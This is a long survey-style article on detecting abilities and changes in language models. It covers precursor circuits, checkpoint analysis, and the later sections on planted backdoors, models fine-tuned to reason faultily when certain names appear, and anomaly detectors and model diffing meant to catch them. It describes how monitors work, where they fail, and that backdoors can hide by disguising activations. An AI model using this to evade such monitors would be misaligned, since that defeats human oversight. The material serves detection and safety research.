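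In a harder, blind test, Howe fixed the rule in a public, time-stamped record before starting new runs, then scored it once. The rule predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct in all ten runs of a wider model trained on text with less repetition, and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. Six further runs that could not gain the ability produced no false alarms. Howe kept the record in the project's own repository rather than with a third party.

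The 975-step gap depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm step was a fairly constant fraction of the step at which the ability appeared, with a median of 84%. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportional rule, under which the ability should appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, that means between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule passed its own blind test in all five runs, but its intervals are much wider and Howe cannot yet explain the fraction.

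### False alarms in a language built to cause them

Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the ability never appears. Howe built some by removing all repetition from the training text, so that induction would not help the model predict it. In others, Howe used a one-layer model, which cannot form the two-layer mechanism.

Without repetition, the previous-token head did not form or set off the alarm, although Howe had expected it to do both. In the simple artificial language, the current token was enough to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token would not have improved a model's predictions. The highest score in each of the ten runs without repetition was between 0.036 and 0.061, well under the threshold.

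To try to trigger false alarms, Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depends on the previous one. A previous-token head is useful there whether or not anything repeats. In each of ten runs where induction could not form, the precursor still appeared and set off the alarm. To address this, Howe also required a modest early improvement in the copying behaviour itself at the same moment.

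| Ten runs in which induction could not form | False alarms from the precursor alone | False alarms from the combined signal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Trap language | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The behavioural sign was also unreliable alone, giving brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs in the trap language. In the ten runs in that language that did gain the ability, the combined signal ranked the runs in the correct order of when they gained it, and appeared a median of 1,900 steps beforehand.

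The precursor's perfect record in the simple language was weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere. A circuit can form because it helps with some other task, in which case the expected ability may not follow. The combined signal raised no false alarms in the study's 33 blocked runs, but even if those runs were a fair sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. The runs also came from a few related designs, and another kind of trap could defeat the signal.

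Howe found worse problems in an earlier part of the project, which used 466 grokking runs. In one set of arithmetic tasks, no forecaster could keep its false alarm rate below 5%, because some runs that would never succeed showed more signs of progress than runs that were about to succeed. In another set, on recognising handwritten digits, the forecaster best at avoiding false alarms warned a median of 10,400 steps ahead under ordinary training, but no longer gave useful early warning when the training method changed.

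Howe also examined seven training series released by other groups, from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, and the precursor came before the ability in all of them. An OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens already had the previous-token head but no copying ability. The next usable evidence came at 21 billion tokens, so the lead time is unclear. All five Pythia series gained the ability at about 2.1 billion tokens, which fits the equation based on training settings and leaves almost no variation between runs for a run-by-run forecast to explain.

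### When the random seed decides

Other abilities appear at far less predictable times, and some runs never gain them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of runs that could do the longer sums and one of runs that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped at the size where successful runs became the larger cluster.

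This adds a third explanation to the dispute over emergence between Wei and colleagues, who saw real jumps in ability, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who attributed many of them to the scoring method. A single run can make a real jump even though the chance of a jump changes smoothly. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so scoring does not explain them away.

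They also tested Qwen2.5, an open family of language models. Training a large model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 to random values and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored about 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored about 25% or higher.

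Those groups differ mostly in whether they answer in the required format. A model scoring near 0% may have learned as much as one scoring 25%, so the experiment is better evidence about whether a model's knowledge will show in its answers than about whether it has gained new knowledge. The result is still a warning for anyone who relies on training loss, which formed one smooth cluster across the 80 runs, with no sign of the split that appeared in the loss on exam questions.

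In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same randomness in ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Their tasks included copying a sequence, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to. They counted an ability as present when the model's most likely next token was correct on a chosen example.

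Some of the smaller models never succeeded at the copying task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Models of the same size gained the ability at widely different points in training, and larger ones gained it earlier on average. The task with two named people was harder, and most seeds still often failed it at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

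To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before a model gained an ability and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the necessary processing once it attended to the right tokens. Part of the ability was therefore latent, in the sense used for detectors. Because the experiment needs the later checkpoint, it can explain a jump only after it has happened and cannot forecast it.

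These tests are narrow because each relied mainly on a single example, and different examples of the same task could become solvable at different times. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and larger models were more consistent in the tasks studied. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the extra Pythia runs, concluded that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. It used broader measures such as benchmark performance, which can stay steady while individual abilities appear and disappear.

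### What one training run can show

Suppose 30% of training runs at one model size gain an ability, and 70% do at a larger size. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed. This would look like a threshold between the two sizes, although models of either size can gain the ability. There is also a 9% chance that the small one succeeds and the large one fails, which would look as if increasing the size had removed the ability.

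The absence of an ability is just as hard to interpret. If one run fails to gain a dangerous ability, the same recipe with another seed might produce it. Even if ten out of ten runs fail to gain it, the true share of runs that would gain it could still be about 26%. Tests on a finished model still apply to that model, but a developer who retrains it from scratch should repeat them.

The same uncertainty makes detectors harder to score. If an alarm fires and no ability follows, the alarm may have been wrong, or the run may have needed more training or a different random seed. Howe could tell these cases apart by building runs in which the ability was impossible, but a developer of a very large model usually has one run and nothing to compare it with.

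### What the researchers had to know beforehand

A few measures require less knowledge of the task. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updated a network on one batch of examples and then another, repeated the two updates in the opposite order, and measured how far apart the results were. This difference rose before the jump in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 that grokked on a task of tracking nested brackets. Nearly every run in both sets grokked, so there is little evidence about how often the measure would give a false alarm. Other general measures have given less warning. According to *ILDR* (2026), the overall size of the weights usually shifts at or after the jump, and measures of the weights' complexity give little lead time.

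Howe also tried a general measure that used no labels. It gave an apparent lead of 34,200 steps on grokking runs but failed a confirmation test Howe had specified in advance. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method.

The more specific precursors all depended on already knowing the ability. Nanda's team needed to know the algorithm the trained network had learned, Chen's team needed sentences with their grammar marked, and Howe needed years of earlier research on induction heads. Even the weight measure for sparse parity, which can be computed without knowing the relevant bits, came from a theory of how networks learn that task. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A developer could monitor the circuits that researchers already understand, but for an ability nobody has named, the developer would not know which circuit to monitor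 and could not design a training run that blocks it.

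## Searching training checkpoints for changes nobody named

Several research groups have tried to find changes during training without starting from a known circuit. They save many checkpoints from one training run, compute some general quantity at each, and look for a sharp change before trying to work out what the model learned. Some split the loss into finer pieces, some compare the text that successive checkpoints generate, and others measure the network's weights or activations.

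### Why a smooth curve could be made of jumps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave a reason to expect hidden jumps. They proposed that a language model's knowledge consists of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that at any moment a model either has a given skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful skills first. Suppose that the k-th skill helps with a fraction of tokens

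pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1),

so that with α at 0.4, for instance, the hundredth skill is useful about 25 times less often than the tenth. If every skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, the loss still to be removed after n skills is proportional to the sum of pₖ over the skills not yet learned, which is roughly n^−α. This is a smooth power law, like the curves that developers see, even though every step along it is a jump.

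Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 sparse parity tasks, some of which came up far more often than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this effect with 64 parity tasks in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task.

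Results on real text are messier. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens draw on many skills at once, though they concede that treating learning as gradual might be simpler. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts well how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

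To look for the skills themselves, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients. A token's gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that token. If a model uses the same part of its network to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted correctly with a loss under 0.1 nats, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups. Many, but not all, of the groups made sense to a reader. Most contained the same token predicted for the same reason. One more abstract group contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence, so the correct answer was a different number each time.

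This procedure works on one finished model, so it lists skills but doesn't show when each one appeared during training. It also covers only tokens the model already predicts well. Even for the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, 10,000 gradients contain 190 billion numbers, and the computing demands kept Michaud and colleagues from trying a larger model. They call the method "neither very principled nor scalable".

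### Splitting each token's loss by direction

If most tokens draw on several skills, the loss on a single token is still an average of sorts, and one skill's jump can disappear among the others. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split each token's loss further. They treat the model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so that training is a path through this space. When the point moves between two checkpoints, the movement along any one direction changes the token's loss by about

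(slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction),

with a small correction for curvature. Suppose that training moves the weights by 0.2 in one direction, where a token's loss has a slope of −3, and by 0.1 in another, where the slope is +2. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.6 nats and the second raises it by 0.2. The ordinary loss curve would show only the net fall of 0.4.

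The full procedure, which they call POLCA, has four steps:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in which the overall loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen.
2. For every token and every direction, add up the contributions over time to get a separate loss curve.
3. Drop any direction in which the average loss rises over training. In each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose loss rises and group the others by the shape of their curves.
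4. Find the sharpest bend in the curves of each group, using the same formula that dated the grammar break in BERT.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first ran POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model they had trained to add three-digit numbers. They knew the model needed skills for handling each digit position and for carrying a one. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not carrying. In the best of these groups for carrying, only 51% of tokens involved a carry, and with random digits nearly half of the tens and hundreds places do anyway. In the best POLCA group, 97% of tokens involved a carry, and the group contained 74% of all carries, excluding tokens the algorithm had set aside as outliers.

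POLCA succeeded in recovering a known answer here, but the 97% is the best result from 50 directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues identified the group by checking which tokens involved carries, and they had tuned the clustering settings on this same task. With random directions, the best group was still 90% carries and contained 66% of all carries. The choice of directions affected timing more. With POLCA's directions, 35.5% of groups had their sharpest bend after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off, compared with 3.1% for random directions. But the formula assigns a date to even a gentle bend, so a group whose loss only fluctuated slightly late in training would also count as a hidden breakthrough.

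They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They started with 30 directions and dropped 4 in which the average loss rose. In 22 of the remaining 26, at least one group had a simple grammatical label, such as tokens that follow a punctuation mark. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. In another direction, two groups moved in opposite ways. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the other phrases that look similar but have a different grammatical function, such as items in a list.

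A program produced the first labels from parts of speech, and the researchers refined them by reading the ten examples nearest each group's centre. English grammar is regular enough that some random groups of tokens should get simple labels by chance. The researchers did not measure how often this would happen, so the figure of 22 out of 26 is hard to judge.

POLCA reduces the dilution problem by never averaging over all tokens, but it cannot find a very rare skill in a small sample. In the Wikipedia experiment, a group had to contain at least 300 of the 12,600 test tokens, so a skill used in fewer than about 2.4% of them could not form its own group. For a skill used in one token in 100,000, the same minimum would require 30 million test tokens and a gradient for each token at every checkpoint. Kangaslahti and colleagues add that larger models are harder to use because of the computation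 needed to find the directions and the need for closely spaced checkpoints.

Minniti and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly, on an even smaller task. They trained a three-layer model on 300 numbers to write out their English names, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. For each word the model had to produce, they estimated how much each stretch of training helped. They then looked for sets of words that had improved together, and stopped when another set would explain less than 3% of the variation. They found 13 candidate skills. Three formed almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the rest formed between about 250 and 1,500 steps.

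From these candidates they built a simplified network of 39 small components, which agreed with the original's top choice 84.7% of the time. They chose the best short description of each component from a prepared list and tested it on fresh examples. A description might be a particular output word in a particular position. For 23 of the 39, the description scored above 0.7 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if a description misses relevant cases or includes irrelevant ones. The prepared list came from the known rules for naming numbers. Minniti and colleagues say they have not yet tested the approach on ordinary language or large models, and that someone would need to check whether the same skills appear in different training runs.

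### Comparing what successive checkpoints write

A simpler approach is to ignore the inside of the model and compare its output. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, borrowed a technique that physicists use to find abrupt changes in matter, such as water freezing, without deciding in advance what to measure. They give a model a prompt and look at the probability of every text it might write in response. If p(x) is the probability of text x just before some point in training and q(x) is its probability just after, their main measure is

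D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. D is 0 if the two versions of the model behave identically and 1 if they never write the same thing. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time before the point and 50% after it, and otherwise answers "no", D is 0.19. A related measure, the total variation distance, is ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, or 0.40 in this example.

Arnold and colleagues estimate D from samples because summing over every possible text is infeasible. For the training experiments, they drew 1,536 ten-token continuations of each prompt at each checkpoint. They can compare two neighbouring checkpoints, or average several on each side to make the measure less sensitive to one odd checkpoint.

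They first showed that the measure, D, works where the answer is obvious. They gave models the statement "T is larger than 42", asked whether it was true or false, and varied T. D peaked clearly at 42 for a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, but was flat for the base models, which had only been through pretraining.

When the prompt was a bare number, the measure peaked between 2020 and 2021 for all the Pythia models. This is probably because Pythia's tokenizer treats numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two. Models that split numbers by a different rule didn't have the peak. The measure had correctly detected a change in output, but the change had nothing to do with ability.

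Arnold and colleagues then applied the measure to Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, using seven very short prompts, such as "I", "You" and a question mark. Besides a large change at the start of training, they found peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single checkpoint whose output differed sharply from that of its neighbours, and the model then returned to roughly its earlier behaviour. They confirmed this by directly comparing the checkpoints on either side, and concluded that the peaks did not mark lasting transitions. When they averaged over six checkpoints on each side, a peak near step 80,000 remained. The weights in one layer were also changing quickly at about that time, but the researchers could not say whether the two were connected.

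Such a monitor can raise false alarms. Three peaks turned out to be temporary oddities, but a developer who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would have investigated all three. The result also depends on the prompts. Ten-token continuations of "I" are unlikely to reveal a new ability in chemistry, and Arnold and colleagues found that different prompts gave peaks at different times. They suggest automatically monitoring many prompts on many topics. This would not require a scoring rule for each topic, but someone would still have to choose the topics.

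In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) also examined the output of a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned Shakespeare one character at a time. In five training runs, the loss fell smoothly while the text changed abruptly around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of correctly formed words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

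Hong and Hong's main statistic is less convincing. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the count by its mean. This ratio is 1 if events occur at random over time (a Poisson process), and they took a fall below 1 as a sign of new structure. But with a fixed number of words per window, the ratio falls whenever accuracy rises. Even if there is no structure and each word is independently correct with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.2 as accuracy rises from 10% to 80%. The changes in word length and misspellings are better evidence of a sudden shift. However, Hong and Hong chose those measures because they expected the model to start forming words, so the search relied partly on predicting what would change.

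### The shape of the loss around the weights

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a measure that requires no prompts and no guess about what the model will learn. It depends on how much someone could change the weights without making the loss worse. Consider all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is within some small amount ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to

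ε^λ,

leaving aside a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. A weight contributes ½ to it if changing that weight raises the loss with the square of the change, ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the weight has no effect. A network with one weight of each kind would have an LLC of ¾. The LLC is therefore a rough count of how many weights the model is really using, and it rises as the model becomes more complex.

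Hoogland and colleagues cannot measure the volume directly, so they estimate it. They start from a checkpoint, change the weights at random while pulling them back towards their starting values, and measure how much higher the loss is on average nearby than at the checkpoint. They plot this estimate over training and mark a boundary wherever the curve briefly levels off. Then they look for changes in the model between one boundary and the next.

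In a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, they found five stages:

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use each token's position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to make better use of earlier text |
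| After 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds. In three of the five, the last stage split into two, but the estimates are noisy late in training and the researchers drew no conclusion from the split.

The agreement with known changes is encouraging, because calculating the LLC requires no information about induction heads. But the test is fairly loose, because the stages are long and the researchers searched for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, using measures from earlier work on induction heads. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level.

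A stage does not always bring an improvement. In a second experiment, Hoogland and colleagues trained a model of about 50,000 parameters to work out a linear relationship from examples in its input. During two of the later stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. An alarm at the start of those stages would have signaled a real change in the model, but a safety team looking for a new ability would have found a new weakness.

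Estimating the LLC for the language model took about 200 hours on an A100 GPU. With lighter settings, each additional run took about 2 hours on a different type of chip. Computing time appears to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If so, a model with 7 billion parameters would take about 470,000 hours at the original settings, or 4,700 at the lighter ones. Hoogland and colleagues expect only broad changes, such as the arrival of induction heads, to affect the LLC enough to create a boundary. Because the LLC describes the whole network with one number, it is likely to miss narrow abilities, much as the overall loss does.

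### Following features through training

A dictionary of features gives many numbers per checkpoint instead of one. Researchers build it by training a second, simpler network to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in activation space, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word ending.

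If researchers build a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they have to match up the features afterwards. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that this matching is prone to error, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds contain partly different features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoid the problem with a crosscoder, a single dictionary that they fit to all the checkpoints at once. For an input x, every checkpoint θ shares the same feature activities fᵢ(x), but each has its own direction dᵢ for each feature:

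activations of checkpoint θ ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ(θ) + a constant.

Training the crosscoder penalises using many directions or long ones, so a feature's direction shrinks towards zero length at any checkpoint where the feature isn't useful. Plotting that length across checkpoints therefore shows when the feature appeared and whether it lasted.

Ge and colleagues applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present before training began, when the weights were still random, and later faded, so a feature's presence in a dictionary doesn't prove that the model has learned anything. Most of the other features began forming around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and most of those lasted. Among 100 features that another language model rated for complexity, those that respond to more complex patterns tended to peak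 later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

Ge and colleagues also searched the larger model for types of feature that earlier research had described. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits what researchers know about how induction heads form, but the dates are harder to explain, because the Pythia models Howe examined could already copy repeated sequences after 2.1 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. The mismatch may arise because Ge and colleagues looked at only one middle layer, or because many induction features refine a skill the model already had. Either way, when a feature appears is a poor guide to when the model first gained the related ability.

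Features can also change while a benchmark score stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three checkpoints at a time. It describes features that at first detected particular word fragments and came to respond to whole grammatical categories, even after accuracy had levelled off. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) built dictionaries for models of different sizes and at different stages of training. They report that features for particular subjects appear at clear thresholds in both size and training.

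The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia is the largest model whose training run any of the five main studies searched for unnamed changes using internal measurements. The 2026 work has mostly made the search easier to run or to check. For example, *Learning to Read Out* fits its dictionary to the weights that turn a model's final activations into token predictions, so it needs only the saved checkpoints and no text to run through them.

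### From a hit to a named ability

The five main studies differ widely in how well anyone could check their results:

| Study | Largest model searched | Main cost | Check against a known answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | 19 million parameters | A gradient for each of 10,000 tokens | For the theory, but not for the clusters in real text | Not counted |
| Arnold and colleagues | Pythia models, from a set of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 1,536 samples per prompt and checkpoint | For changes in the prompt, but not for changes in training | Not counted, though they rejected three peaks |
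| Hoogland and colleagues | 3 million | About 200 processor-hours | Partial, against stages that earlier work had described | Not counted |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | 40 million | Gradients at closely spaced checkpoints | Yes, for carrying in addition | Not counted |
| Ge and colleagues | 6.9 billion | One large dictionary fitted to 32 checkpoints | Partial, against known types of feature | Not counted |

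None of the studies measured lead time either, and some of the methods would be hard to use during training. POLCA can't select which directions to keep until the run ends, and a crosscoder has to be refitted to include a new checkpoint. Arnold's measure needs only the checkpoints on either side of a point, so it could flag a change soon after it happens, but it would then risk flagging oddities that don't last.

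Researchers could check the LLC for false alarms by using Howe's method to train the same model on text without repetition. If the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps mark the growth of induction heads, they should disappear or move. If they stayed, they would have some other cause.

Someone also has to interpret the hits. The crosscoder for the smaller Pythia model had 98,304 features. At five minutes per feature, reading the passages that activate them most would take one person over 8,000 hours, or about four working years. Language models can draft labels for the features, but these labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from what the model can do with it. Ge and colleagues connected features to performance by estimating how much each one contributed to a score on tasks such as matching verbs to their subjects, but they had to choose the tasks first.

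A label becomes a claim about ability once it predicts how the model will do on new inputs. If a group of tokens reflects carrying, a checkpoint from before the break should get new sums right when they need no carry and fail when they do, and a later checkpoint should get both kinds right. For the Wikipedia group, a tester could write new sentences that call for "to" or "from" after the first clause and compare checkpoints on those. Kangaslahti and colleagues checked their Wikipedia labels only against examples they had used in choosing the labels. The new sentences would form a small benchmark, which a tester can write only after the search has turned up a candidate ability to test.

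## Looking for planted changes in activations and weights

In the studies that searched training checkpoints, researchers could not count what they had missed, because nobody knew everything the models had learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a change in a model themselves, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

Most planted changes are not strictly abilities. The most common is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a trigger (a particular word or topic). Others include false beliefs, odd preferences and the removal of knowledge.

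### Flagging unusual activations

One family of detectors looks for inputs that a model processes in an unusual way. The developer collects inputs on which the model is known to behave properly and records the activations at some layer. From these come a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. A new input with activations x gets a score called the Mahalanobis distance,

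D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

which measures how far x is from the mean relative to normal variation. Suppose a layer had only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean on a graph. But D is 1.0 for the first and 4.5 for the second, because these two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

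Real layers are much larger. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse when there are fewer trusted inputs than activations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a constant to the diagonal of Σ so that it can be inverted. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) ignores the correlations and divides each deviation by its own standard deviation. It applies this to the change in activations from one layer to the next, and reports that the clearest anomalies are in directions that hardly vary on clean inputs.

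The developer can set a threshold using trusted inputs that were left out of the fit, much as De Negri and colleagues did for repetition loops. The false alarm rate should then stay about the same as long as later inputs resemble the trusted ones.

### Quirky models

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, uses signals like this one to detect when a model answers for unusual reasons, even if nobody understands its reasoning. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested the idea on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned a character like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". The detectors had to tell the two kinds of prompt apart after seeing trusted examples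 of only the first kind.

In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every quirky one used Bob, so a detector could succeed just by detecting any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector's scores on Mistral fell or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition.

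They tried many combinations of internal measurements and scoring rules. The average AUROC for each task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
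| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Three of Llama's low scores are weak evidence about the detectors, because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the test questions about hemispheres, implication and science. It did learn this for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than chance on average. The science questions were also flawed because even normal test prompts differed from the trusted ones. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

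Averaged over tasks, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. If the scores for normal and quirky prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch a little over a third of the quirky prompts on Mistral and just under a quarter on Llama. Combining detectors may not help much, because the activation-based detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a quite different rule that compares each input with its nearest neighbours.

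The detectors may also have responded to the character more than to the faulty reasoning. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where both characters would give the same answer (0.83) than on those where their answers would differ (0.79).

A more recent method does better on backdoors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates how far a model's response to an input can be traced to trusted data, and flags the response as suspicious if the connection is weak. It reports AUROCs above 0.98 for several types of backdoor in language models, even when the attacker has disguised the activations.

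### An unusual input is not a new ability

Even a perfect detector of this kind could miss a new ability, because it compares one model's activations on different inputs, while a new ability is a difference between two models on the same input. Suppose a new model can plan a chemical synthesis that the old one could not. Its activations on chemistry questions may be normal for that model, and then the detector would not fire. But a question in an unfamiliar dialect could trigger it even if the model hasn't changed.

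Fitting μ and Σ to the old model and then scoring the new model's activations would not solve this. Further training shifts the activations on many inputs unrelated to the new ability, and if the two models have layers of different sizes, the formula doesn't apply.

Model diffing compares the two models directly. One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Ge and colleagues used to follow features through a single training run. When researchers fit one to two models, A and B, each feature has a direction in each model's activations. The relative length

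R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

is near 1 if the feature is useful only for reconstructing model A's activations, near 0 if it is useful only for model B's, and near 0.5 if both models use it about equally. The features near 1 or 0 are candidates for what changed.

Many of these candidates are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with the chat model made from it and describes two causes. In complete shrinkage, the training penalty on long directions reduces a feature's direction in the base model to zero even though the base model represents the concept. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept with one feature in the chat model but with a combination of other features in the base model. Most of the features that a standard crosscoder marked as exclusive to the chat model had one of these problems. A crosscoder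 that limits the number of active features instead of penalising long directions is less prone to them.

A crosscoder can also miss real differences. Its training rewards features that help reconstruct both models' activations, so it tends to learn shared features first and features found in only one model late or not at all.

### Traces of narrow training

A much simpler comparison works surprisingly well when the fine-tuning was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each position. They converted the average difference into a list of related words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which exaggerated whatever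 the fine-tuning had taught. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes answered unrelated requests with baking manuals.

They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, some hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. An AI agent received the word lists and exaggerated outputs, could give both models five prompts, and then had to say what the fine-tuning was about. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent without this information did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. All 33 models had something to find, so the experiment did not measure how often the method raises false alarms.

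Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cakes all the time. When they replaced the part of the activations containing the trace with the base model's, the fine-tuned model did worse on its training texts and, in two of three cases, better on ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above the level for identifying the general subject. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

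Comparing the two models' outputs is more robust to mixed training data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) fed ordinary text to both models and listed the 100 tokens that the fine-tuned model raised most at each position, relative to the base model. They ranked the tokens by how often they appeared on these lists. The rankings contained more relevant words than the activation method's at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated texts for each training text.

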